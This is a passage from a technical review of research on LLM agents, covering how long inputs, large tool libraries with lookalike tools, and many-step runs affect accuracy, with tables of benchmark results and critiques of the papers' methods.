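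Dilution can't have played any part in the masked experiment, because the software left the filler out of the sum and *n* was as small as in the short input. Accuracy still fell by 7.9 to 50 points, and in five of the eight rows it fell further than with visible blanks. Distance is the obvious candidate for another cause. Llama and Mistral calculate scores partly from how far apart two tokens are, so a gap of 30,000 positions can change the score itself. If the gap cut the relevant token's advantage from 10 to 5, to use invented figures, its weight among 1,000 other tokens would fall from 0.96 to 0.13, a greater loss than a hundredfold increase in filler causes. Du and colleagues suggest that the models acquired a bias towards certain positions in training, which resembles the explanation for why models use information in the middle of the input less well.

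The distance between evidence and question can't be the whole cause either. When the blanks came before the evidence, that distance stayed the same, but accuracy still fell by 7 to 20 points. Dilution may explain that loss, or the unusual input may, since 30,000 blanks in a row are rare in training data. Unusual input may also have affected the result with the masked gap.

Du and colleagues attribute all of these losses to length, but the loss with masked filler would be better described as a position effect, because the filler increased the distance between the evidence and the question. In models that represent position as distance, putting masked filler before the evidence would leave the calculation practically the same as for the short input. Extra tokens can therefore do harm in these models only by taking attention or by pushing other tokens apart, and both usually happen when an agent's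 input grows.

### Larger models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models on the version with blanks between the evidence and the question. The table shows the score without filler and the change in points at each length.

| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sums | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 87.8 | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
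| GPT-4o, MMLU | 82.4 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude, GSM8K | 95.3 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| Claude, MMLU | 82.2 | −41.7 | −38.8 | −67.6 |
| Claude, HumanEval | 90.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0, sums | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0, GSM8K | 83.2 | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0, MMLU | 81.9 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0, HumanEval | 86.0 | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

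Claude's results on the sums are left out here because the paper gives the same four figures for them as for HumanEval. The figures most likely belong to HumanEval, because the starting score of 90.2% matches 148 of its 164 problems, while every other starting score on the sums is a whole number. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.5 in its table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its text.

Most of the losses are much smaller than those of Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o and Gemini did the sums reliably at every length, and Gemini got better at grade-school maths when blank space separated the problem from the question. The exception is Claude on MMLU, which ended at 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Claude's low score probably came more from failing to answer in the required form than from choosing wrong answers. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation check on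 these models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the table doesn't show whether the models had found the evidence when they failed.

All five models are now old, and pseudo-words hardly changed the average accuracy of the newer GPT-5.5. With a model like Llama-3.1-8B, the 19,000 extra tokens of tool definitions could easily make the invoice-repair agent succeed in 15 fewer runs out of 100. With a strong 2026 model, they probably couldn't cause such a drop, at least not through the effect of length on a single step, and the tester would do better to check the wiki page and the similar tools first.

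### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can recite the relevant parts of a long input but cannot use them, having it recite them first may help. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant parts, then started afresh with a short prompt that contained only the copied text and the problem.

On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, the method raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of this gain was unrelated to length, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the filler. But the filler lowered accuracy by only 9.5 points with the method, compared with 35.1 points without it.

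GPT-4o gained much less when Du and colleagues tested it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established benchmark for long inputs. On the harder task, its accuracy rose from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000 tokens, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 and from 71.2% to 73.2% at 4,000. The gain was about the same at the longest length as at the shortest, so it probably didn't come from shortening the input.

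With this method, the model also can't recover from copying the wrong passage in the first step, because the right one is no longer in its context. Du and colleagues say that the open models scored worse on RULER with the method than without it because retrieval failed, and they didn't report those results.

Reasoning at length before answering may bring some of the same benefit without a second prompt, because the model can restate the facts close to the point where it needs them. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) showed that long-context models failed at some basic lookups, and that prompting them to take enough reasoning steps largely solved the problem. This may be one reason current models, which usually reason before they answer, handle long inputs better than the models of 2023 and 2024.

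### Scores at up to a million tokens

Developers now mostly report long-context performance with MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). In OpenAI's version, the model reads a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing. In the common "8-needle" setting, the user makes one request eight times, such as for a poem about penguins, and the model has to reproduce a particular one of the eight poems, such as the fifth. The other seven are very easy to confuse with it because they answer the same request.

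The table shows percentage scores on MRCR v2, the second version of the test. The GPT figures are OpenAI's own, and the Gemini figures come from Google DeepMind's model cards, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The Claude figures come from the website All Things How, which took them from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000 to 1 million) |
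| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3 (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 (average at 128,000) | 26.3 (1 million) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8 (average at 128,000) | 54.0 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 (256,000) | 78.3 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 (256,000) | 32.2 (1 million) |

Every model scores lower on longer inputs, though for GPT-6 Astra the difference is less than 4 points. Scores have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports scores of 76% for Opus 4.6 with a million tokens and 18.5% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. At the shorter length, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports 97.0%, about 5 points more than the previous version.

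Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of such results, warns that MRCR v2 scores from different sources are not directly comparable, partly because OpenAI ran its models with a very high reasoning setting. The scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are the highest each model achieved at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI and Google also use their own versions of the test. *100-LongBench* (2025) criticizes most long-context benchmarks for not separating the effect of length from a model's baseline ability. A model that scores low at a million tokens may also do badly at 10,000, so it is safer to compare each model with itself at a shorter length.

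Even that comparison doesn't isolate length. The number of identical requests stays at eight, but a longer conversation contains more of everything else, including poems on other subjects and other kinds of text about penguins. How much harder this makes the test is uncertain. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the input length and the position of the relevant information constant. More documents lowered the performance of most models, by up to 20%, but didn't affect Qwen2.5. In tests that lengthen the input by adding separate items, some of the apparent effect of length may come from the number of items.

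The problem is more serious with GraphWalks, another common test. The input is a list of connections between points, and in one version the model has to find all the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. A longer input is a larger network, with more connections to check at every step. A person working by hand would also make more mistakes on a larger network, so a drop in the score as the input grows may be due to the extra work. But GraphWalks requires the model to use what it finds, while MRCR mainly requires it to find and copy the right text. The experiments with Llama and Mistral showed that a model can do that and still fail at a simple sum. On GraphWalks inputs of over 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%.

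Performance on long inputs doesn't always improve along with other abilities. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the MRCR score at 256,000 tokens fell from 91.9% to 59.2%, while the score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%. A tester who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 but kept a scaffold that fills the context with hundreds of thousands of tokens might well see the agent's score fall.

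## Choosing from a large set of tools

When the invoice-repair agent goes from 5 tools to 100, its input gets longer and the model has 20 times as many options each time it acts. The extra options could hurt performance even in a model that handles long inputs perfectly, especially if several look right.

### Not shown, not chosen, or called wrongly

Suppose the agent has edited the code and now has to run the shop's tests. If the scaffold shows the model only some of the 100 tools, the test runner may be missing. Even if it is there, the model may choose a similar tool that tests the published version on the build server. The model may also choose the correct runner but give it the wrong folder. A maximal scaffold, which shows all 100 tools, rules out the missing tool but makes a wrong choice more likely. Whether the model gives the right folder depends more on how well the tool's description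 explains its parameters.

Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *JTPRO*, measured wrong tool choices and wrong arguments separately, using tests in which the model saw every tool. They compared each call with a reference call, without running the tools. One test, which they built at Oracle and have not released, has 124 business tools with up to 12 parameters each. On its 404 requests, GPT-5 chose the right tool 94.1% of the time but got the whole call right only 68.8% of the time, so about a quarter of the calls with the right tool had mistakes in the arguments. Another test, SEAL-Tools, has 1,138 tools, and each request needs about three of them. GPT-5's selection accuracy there was 84.5%, and it got only 28.8% of requests entirely right.

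Better instructions fixed many of these mistakes. Ghoshal and colleagues used a language model to analyze failed calls on labelled examples and rewrite the general prompt and the tool descriptions. On the business tools, the new text raised GPT-5's overall success from 68.8% to 84.7%, while selection accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Part of the gain in overall success may come from learning how the reference calls write dates or limits, conventions that a real tool might not require. Even so, having 124 tools to choose from did not cause most of the original 31% failure rate.

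### Accuracy with 5 to 200 skills

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how selection accuracy changes with the number of options. Li studied skills, which are sets of instructions that a model can choose to follow, each with a name and a short description. A skill need not call outside software, but the model chooses one the same way it chooses a tool, by reading a list of descriptions.

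Li generated 200 skills in eight areas, such as mathematics, coding and translation, and randomly drew libraries of 5 to 200 skills from them. For each library, Li wrote tasks that each matched one skill, such as "What is the sum of 23, 45, and 67?" for "Calculate Sum". The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had to reply with only the skill's identifier, so they could not reason in writing first. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

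To describe the decline, Li fitted the formula

accuracy = α / (1 + (*S*/κ)^γ)

where *S* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a very small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. With 20 skills, *S*/κ is 0.218, which raised to the power 1.72 gives 0.073, so the predicted accuracy is 0.97/1.073, or 0.90. With 200 skills the same term is 3.82, and the prediction is 0.97/4.82, or 0.20.

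GPT-4o, the larger model, had a κ of 83.5, slightly below GPT-4o-mini's. Li suggests that the difference may be due to chance, or that a more capable model is not necessarily better at telling many similar options apart.

Longer input probably doesn't explain the decline. In a separate experiment, Li added each skill's full instructions to the list, in versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens per skill. With 150 skills, accuracy was about the same whether the instructions took up about 4,500 tokens or 45,000. This fits the earlier finding that tens of thousands of blank tokens did GPT-4o little harm.

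### Is there a threshold?

Li's fitted formula describes a smooth decline in accuracy as the skill library grows. Li nevertheless calls the result a "phase transition", in which accuracy stays stable up to a critical library size and then drops sharply. If accuracy did drop that way, a developer could safely add skills up to the critical size and would have to stop there. The table shows the formula's predictions for GPT-4o-mini and how many percentage points accuracy falls with each additional skill at each library size.

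| Skills | Predicted accuracy | Points lost per additional skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 72% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 45% | 0.4 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.1 |

Accuracy falls fastest at about 42 skills, where each added skill lowers it by 0.65 points, hardly more than at 20. By the time the library reaches κ, the decline is already slowing. A γ of 10 would produce something like a real threshold, with accuracy at 97% for 50 skills and below 1% for 150. Li's values of 1.72 and 1.56 are far lower, and the formula fits the measurements well, so the measured accuracy can't drop very sharply either. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says that accuracy "degrades steadily" beyond 30 skills, which is the better description.

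Li warns against reading κ as the point at which problems start, but the paper's guidelines advise developers to compare the size of their skill library with a κ of 50 to 100, beyond which Li says performance degrades sharply. By Li's formula, a developer who followed that advice and stopped at 50 skills would already have an agent that picks the wrong skill 28% of the time.

### What lookalikes do

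Li also tested whether similarity between skills causes more errors than library size. The experiment started with 5 to 20 clearly different skills and gave each one zero, one or two similar competitors. With 20 different skills and no competitors, both models chose correctly every time. With one competitor per skill, accuracy fell by 7 to 30 points, and with two it fell by 17 to 63. In a library of 30 skills, made up of 10 original skills with two competitors each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

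In the clearest comparison, replacing 20 different skills with 10 skills and a similar competitor for each lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 points. Both libraries had 20 skills, so the similarity between skills must have caused the loss.

But it is doubtful that these losses reflect real mistakes. Li describes competitors as skills with similar descriptions but different functions, such as computing an average and computing a sum. The examples in the appendix, however, are synonyms. "Calculate Sum" competes with "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and "Write Email" with "Compose Email" and "Draft Email". An agent that picked "Compute Total" to add three numbers would get the right answer, but Li's scoring would count the choice as wrong. GPT-4o-mini's 37% is close to the 33% expected from choosing among three synonyms at random.

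The same problem may affect the main result. The 200 skills come from 40 categories of five skills each. A model that always recognised the right category but picked at random among its skills would get half the tasks right for a category with two skills in the library, and a fifth for a category with five. Its overall accuracy would therefore be the number of categories in the library divided by the number of skills. For the complete library, that is 40 divided by 200, or 20%, the same score as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For the smaller libraries, the expected number of categories in a random draw can be calculated with simple probability.

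| Skills in library | Categories expected | Right category, random skill | Li's formula, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 96% | 96% |
| 20 | 16.5 | 83% | 90% |
| 50 | 30.7 | 61% | 72% |
| 100 | 38.8 | 39% | 45% |
| 150 | 40.0 | 27% | 29% |
| 200 | 40.0 | 20% | 20% |

The size of a library doesn't itself affect the imaginary model, yet its accuracy falls in nearly the same way as the real models' did. Li's curve is therefore weak evidence for a limit on how many options a model can handle, because Li drew the libraries in a way that gave larger ones more lookalikes. The calculation assumes that the five skills in a category are nearly interchangeable, which the paper doesn't show for all 40.

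Another of Li's experiments suggests that library size also matters somewhat. It used up to 120 skills, in groups of three synonyms, and compared choosing from the whole list with choosing a group first and then a skill within it. For the larger libraries, GPT-4o-mini scored about 45% with the whole list and 83 to 85% in two stages. Both methods included the same synonyms, so the longer list must have made the intended skill harder to pick. Something evidently distinguished that skill from its synonyms, perhaps its wording or position, since in Li's sample prompt it comes first and shares the word "sum" with the task. GPT-4o gained only 9 to 10 points from the two stages.

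If two lookalike tools do the same thing, a real agent can use either. The choice matters in the invoice example because the two test runners run the same tests on different code. Li measured only which skill the models chose, so the results don't show which choices would have been harmful.

### Newer models with 100 to 1,000 tools

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested four models, some of them newer, on 102 short tasks with calendars, emails and files. The models had all 100 tools available at every step. These included near-duplicates, such as one tool for searching emails and another for searching email identifiers, and tools from unrelated fields such as payments and security. Babu and Iyer simulated the results of each call, so the outcome depended mainly on which tools the models chose.

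Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task, Nova 2 Pro Preview completed 83%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%. These models had the same tools and tasks, so a single limit on the number of tools is unlikely to hold for all models. The tasks were easy in one respect, because the scaffold showed the model at every step what it had already found.

A high success rate can hide poor tool choices. Nova 2 Lite made an average of 1.1 wrong tool calls per task and still completed every task, since many wrong calls only added a step. Babu and Iyer count a call as wrong if it departs from the one sequence they had in mind, so some of these calls may have been reasonable alternatives. They also counted premature calls. To move a dentist's appointment, for example, the agent has to find the calendar entry before updating it, so calling the update tool first is an error even though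 the task requires that tool. Nova 2 Lite made about one premature attempt to update, send, share or delete something for every nine tasks. In a live email account, such a call could do damage that the success rate doesn't reflect.

Ghoshal and colleagues also used the ToolACE benchmark, which tests scale more directly. They kept the same 121 requests and increased the number of tools to 536 or 1,036, which they round to 500 and 1,000. The table shows the percentages with the original prompts and descriptions.

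| Model | Right tool, 500 | Right tool, 1,000 | Whole call right, 500 | Whole call right, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.8 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| o3-mini | 70.8 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 62.7 | 62.4 |

Selection accuracy fell for all three models when the number of tools doubled, but only o3-mini's 12-point drop is large for a test with so few requests. GPT-5's selection accuracy fell 5 points, but its overall success rate barely fell, possibly because it would have got the arguments wrong anyway on most of the requests where it now chose the wrong tool.

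Doubling the number of tools also mattered less than how clearly the descriptions distinguished them. With the rewritten prompt and descriptions, GPT-5 got 73.6% of calls right with 1,000 tools, 11 percentage points more than with 500 tools and the original text. For example, the benchmark had two tools for listing countries, get_all_countries and get_countries_list, and the model chose the wrong one for a request about investments. The new descriptions assign investment questions to get_countries_list and all others to get_all_countries. This rule is useful if the two tools return different things, but if they return the same list, it only gives the model the answer that the benchmark scores as correct, and the objection to Li's synonyms applies here too.

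The three benchmarks together show that the number of tools alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to choose the right one. GPT-5 chose the right tool 94% of the time from 124 tools, 73% from about 500 and 84.5% from 1,138. The tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the largest set was not the hardest to choose from.

### When the model sees only part of the library

A large library can do harm even if the model sees only a few tools at a time. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models libraries of 100, 250 and 500 small programs for scientific calculations, such as converting units or applying the gas laws. For each search, the software showed the model the three programs whose descriptions best matched the request, so the list didn't grow with the library. The software searched with either the whole question or each step a model had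 divided it into.

Lu and colleagues report results for three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B) in four subjects with the two search methods, giving 24 comparisons. As the number of programs grew from 100 to 500, accuracy fell in 18 comparisons and rose in 6, with an average loss of about 2 points. Average accuracy barely changed for GPT-3.5-turbo but fell about 2 points for GPT-4o and about 4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

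In most cases the models still did better with 500 programs than with none. The worst exception was Qwen2.5-7B on materials science when it searched with the whole question. It scored 30.1% without tools, 35.8% with a library of 100 programs and 24.0% with a library of 500.

The paper calls this "tool overload" and offers two explanations. More programs mean more near matches, which can push the right one out of the top three. Even if the right one stays, the other two are likely to resemble it more closely, which makes choosing harder. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often the right program was among those shown, so their results can't separate the two explanations. A tester who sees an agent get worse as its library grows should first check how often the right tool is shown, because better search can bring back a missing tool but won't help a model that picks the wrong one of three.

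### Tools from separate teams

Lookalike tools often arise because nobody designs the whole set. An agent may connect to services from several teams or companies, each with its own tools for searching, creating and deleting. Even well-designed services can clash when the same model has access to both. Microsoft Research calls this tool-space interference.

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation, using the example of a large company where each department maintains its own tools and one agent is the entry point to all of them. The test has 1,588 tasks in 42 fields and six successive versions of the tool collection. Between versions, the researchers renamed some tools, split others into several steps and merged others into one. They sometimes kept the old tool alongside the new one, and made some descriptions incomplete or out of date. The agent has to find suitable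 tools, ask a simulated user for missing details and make the right changes in a database.

The table shows results for some of the agents. For each task, Qiao and colleagues worked out the most efficient sequence of calls. "Needed tools shown" is the share of the tools in that sequence that were shown to the agent after it searched. "Shown tools needed" is the share of the tools shown that belonged to the sequence. All figures are percentages.

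| Agent | Needed tools shown | Shown tools needed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 90.4 | 19.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.5 | 19.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | 18.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.0 | 18.2 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.5 in Codex found nine in ten of the tools it needed, but four in five of the tools it found were unnecessary. For a task that takes four tools, this means a list of roughly 18, of which three or four are needed. That is shorter than any of the limits people usually recommend. But the agent built the list by searching for tools that match the task, so many of the other 14 probably look suitable. Some may be suitable, because a tool from a slower but valid sequence also counts as unnecessary.

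All the agents in the table had about the same share of unnecessary tools, so that share can't explain why some completed more tasks than others. Broadly, the agents that found more of the needed tools did better. In Codex, GPT-5.5 found 9 percentage points more of the needed tools than on its own and completed nearly 11 points more tasks, though its share of unnecessary tools was no lower. Codex differs from the plain model in other ways too, so the better search may not be the only reason. But missing tools can sharply reduce success when a task needs several. If each of four needed tools were found 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be found in only 66% of tasks.

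Qiao and colleagues provide better evidence about clutter from an experiment in which they controlled the tools available to a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In one condition, the model had every tool that the task uses in any of the six versions. In the next, it had only the tools relevant to the current version. Both conditions included every tool it needed, so the second removed only outdated and overlapping alternatives. With these removed, the model completed more tasks and took more efficient routes. Also giving it the ideal sequence of calls brought no further improvement. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty was mostly in using the tools correctly, and less in planning.

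Overlapping tools also make successful runs longer. On tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in Codex, its efficiency averaged 64% of the ideal, or about 11 calls where 7 would be enough.

### How many tools are too many?

Several limits on the number of tools have been suggested. Anthropic gives a range of 30 to 50 but no measurements to support it. Li's results could support a limit of 20, since accuracy stayed above 90% up to that point, but accuracy also depended on how similar the skills were. With 20 skills, it was 100% when all of them were different, about 95% when they were selected at random, and 70 to 82% when they came in pairs of similar skills. Li's guidelines give a range of 50 to 100, based on a formula that fits results from two 2024 models. Those models had to answer without reasoning, and their wrong answers may often have been synonyms of the right one.

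Tests on newer models don't establish a limit on the number of tools either. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with 100 tools, while GPT-5.5 in Codex failed more than half of its tasks in Δτ-Bench. If a typical Δτ-Bench task needs only a handful of tools, GPT-5.5 had far fewer than 100. The Δτ-Bench tasks are much harder, so the comparison doesn't show that having fewer tools hurts performance. But staying below 20 or 50 tools doesn't guarantee good performance, and exceeding those numbers doesn't always lead to failure.

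A low limit on the number of tools can cause failures, because it may exclude the tool the task needs. Babu and Iyer also ran their tasks with only the 5 or 10 tools whose descriptions shared the most words with the task. Average success was 83% with all 100 tools, 72% with 10 and 61% with 5.

It is more useful to ask which tools a model could confuse and what would happen if it did. In the invoice example, most of the 95 added tools are unrelated to running tests, and a current model will probably ignore them at that step. The second test runner is more likely to cause an error, because its name and description fit the task but its output is wrong for it. Removing that tool, or stating in its description that it tests only the published version, may help the agent more than removing 50 others.

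## Long agent runs: accumulated context or accumulated steps

An agent's input grows with each step it takes. If the invoice-repair agent takes 20 steps instead of 8, it makes 12 more decisions that could go wrong, with the results of more tool calls in its context. Agents fail more often on long runs. This may be because there are more steps that can fail, even if each is as reliable as before, or because the accumulated context makes later steps less reliable.

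### What the number of steps predicts

Suppose a task needs *H* steps and the agent carries out each one correctly with probability *r*, its per-step reliability. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs an error, it completes the task with probability *r*^*H*.

| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
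| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln 0.5 divided by ln *r*. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show in a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same 50% success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

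Real agents repair some of their errors, for instance when a test fails and they go back to the code. If an agent has a reliability of 0.99 per step and notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 0.999, and its chance of succeeding over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Long runs would therefore fail more often than short ones even if context did no harm. An experiment can show that context does harm only if later steps go wrong more often than equally difficult earlier ones.

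### Models that see their own errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single mistake didn't lower the score on later turns.

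Qwen3-32B, the best of seven open models that answered without reasoning first, was almost always right on the first turn. But the share of its runs without any mistake fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. If accuracy fell by turn 100 even with an error-free history, that would suggest the longer context was the cause. The smaller models did worse, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to perfect. Errors in the history made the large models less accurate too, and accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Because the researchers planted the errors, differences in difficulty between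 runs can't explain this decline. They call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their previous answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Working without the old answers is fine for a running total, where the model can do each addition afresh, but an agent repairing software has to build on what it found earlier.

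Something similar happens in more realistic tasks, though the evidence is less rigorous. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating their mistakes. They estimated that such repetition accounted for roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores).

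Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in one reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, which corresponds to a per-step reliability of about 0.9999 if it corrected none of its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model's own earlier text can also harm its performance in a short conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function or a database query, and split each into pieces. They gave fifteen models either the original instruction, all the pieces at once as a list, or one piece per turn from a simulated user.

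Scores were on average 39% lower with one piece per turn than with the original instruction. Scores with the list were 95.1% of those with the original instruction, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The models could often still do the tasks, since their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

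In most of the tasks, the context was too short and the steps were too few to explain such a large drop. The models tended to give a complete answer too early, guess the missing details and then stick to their guesses. In a further test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the list and 59.1% with one piece per turn. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, it scored 76.6%. That message gave the model the same information as the list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come mainly from the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts.

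The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Reasoning may help a model ignore a wrong total but not a wrong assumption about what the user wants. Agents usually receive the whole request at the start, which should partly protect them. But they still learn other facts as they work. The invoice-repair agent, for example, could form a theory about the bug from the ticket and keep to it after reading code that contradicts it.

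### Less context, same number of steps

If accumulated context causes the decline, agents should do better on long tasks when they see less of their history. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this with nine models on three kinds of task: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, and applying a series of edits to a short text. The tasks had 2 to 32 operations and came in three versions.

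- In the natural version, the model received one operation per turn and saw the full history.
- In the compressed version, it received the same operations over the same number of turns, but saw only a carried-over state and the most recent part of the history.
- In the padded version, it received all the operations in a single turn.

Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 in the natural version, 0.69 in the compressed version and 0.40 in the padded version. Chance could easily explain the difference between the natural and padded versions, but not the difference between the natural and compressed versions. If success started at 80% with 2 operations in each version, these slopes would reduce it at 32 operations to about 41% in the natural version, 20% in the compressed version and 45% in the padded version.

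Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, drives the decline, but the results don't establish that. Compression shortened the input but also removed information, so a model that has carried over a wrong balance can no longer go back to the earlier operations and recalculate. A long history may well do harm that is outweighed by the benefit of the information in it. The padded version doesn't separate steps from length either, because more operations still mean more text, but it does suggest that spreading the operations over many turns isn't what makes success decline.

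In the running-total task, by contrast, Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. The task required only the latest total from the history, so older turns could only pass on errors.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found that removing the wrong part of the history can ruin a run. Their agent computed MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model, gpt-oss-120b, had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. The code was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, which implies a per-step reliability of about 0.9975. Another 71 runs produced no code because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run. If these count as failures, per-step reliability is about 0.992.

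Success collapsed when the software deleted the model's reasoning after each turn. It also collapsed when the software kept the reasoning word for word but moved it into the model's visible messages, and the agent usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the reasoning didn't change the amount of text, so the model evidently depended on having its reasoning in the usual place.

The mistakes weren't independent either, although the formula *r*^*H* assumes they are. MD5 has 64 rounds, and seven of the long failed runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did.

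### Does one reliability figure describe a model?

Mittal also uses *r*^*H* to predict how agents will do on longer tasks. From the study's mean per-step reliability of 0.61, the paper projects success rates of 0.42 over 8 steps and 0.24 over 100. The 8-step figure doesn't match the formula, since 0.61 to the power 8 is only about 0.02.

Averaging can explain the mismatch. If each combination of model and task has its own reliability *r*, the average of *r*^*H* across combinations can be far higher than the average reliability raised to the power *H*. In a hypothetical mix where a quarter of the combinations have a reliability of 0.999, a quarter 0.95 and half 0.25, the mean is 0.61, as in the study.

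| Steps | 0.61^*H* | Average over the invented mix | Published projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 15 | below 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | below 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The mix comes within 0.01 of every projected value. The paper doesn't say that it averaged this way, and other mixes could fit as well, but the released data should show whether it did. If so, the figure of 0.24 would mean that about a quarter of the combinations almost always succeed over 100 steps and the rest almost never do, so it would not be a forecast for a typical agent.

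A fourth task, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, fits the formula poorly. If every step is equally reliable, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links, so it should have succeeded in about 76% with 16, but it succeeded in only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where the formula predicts 45%. The percentages suggest only about 15 runs per setting, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance. Accumulated context is an obvious possible reason the longer runs did worse than their number of steps predicts, but Mittal compared the three versions only on the other tasks.

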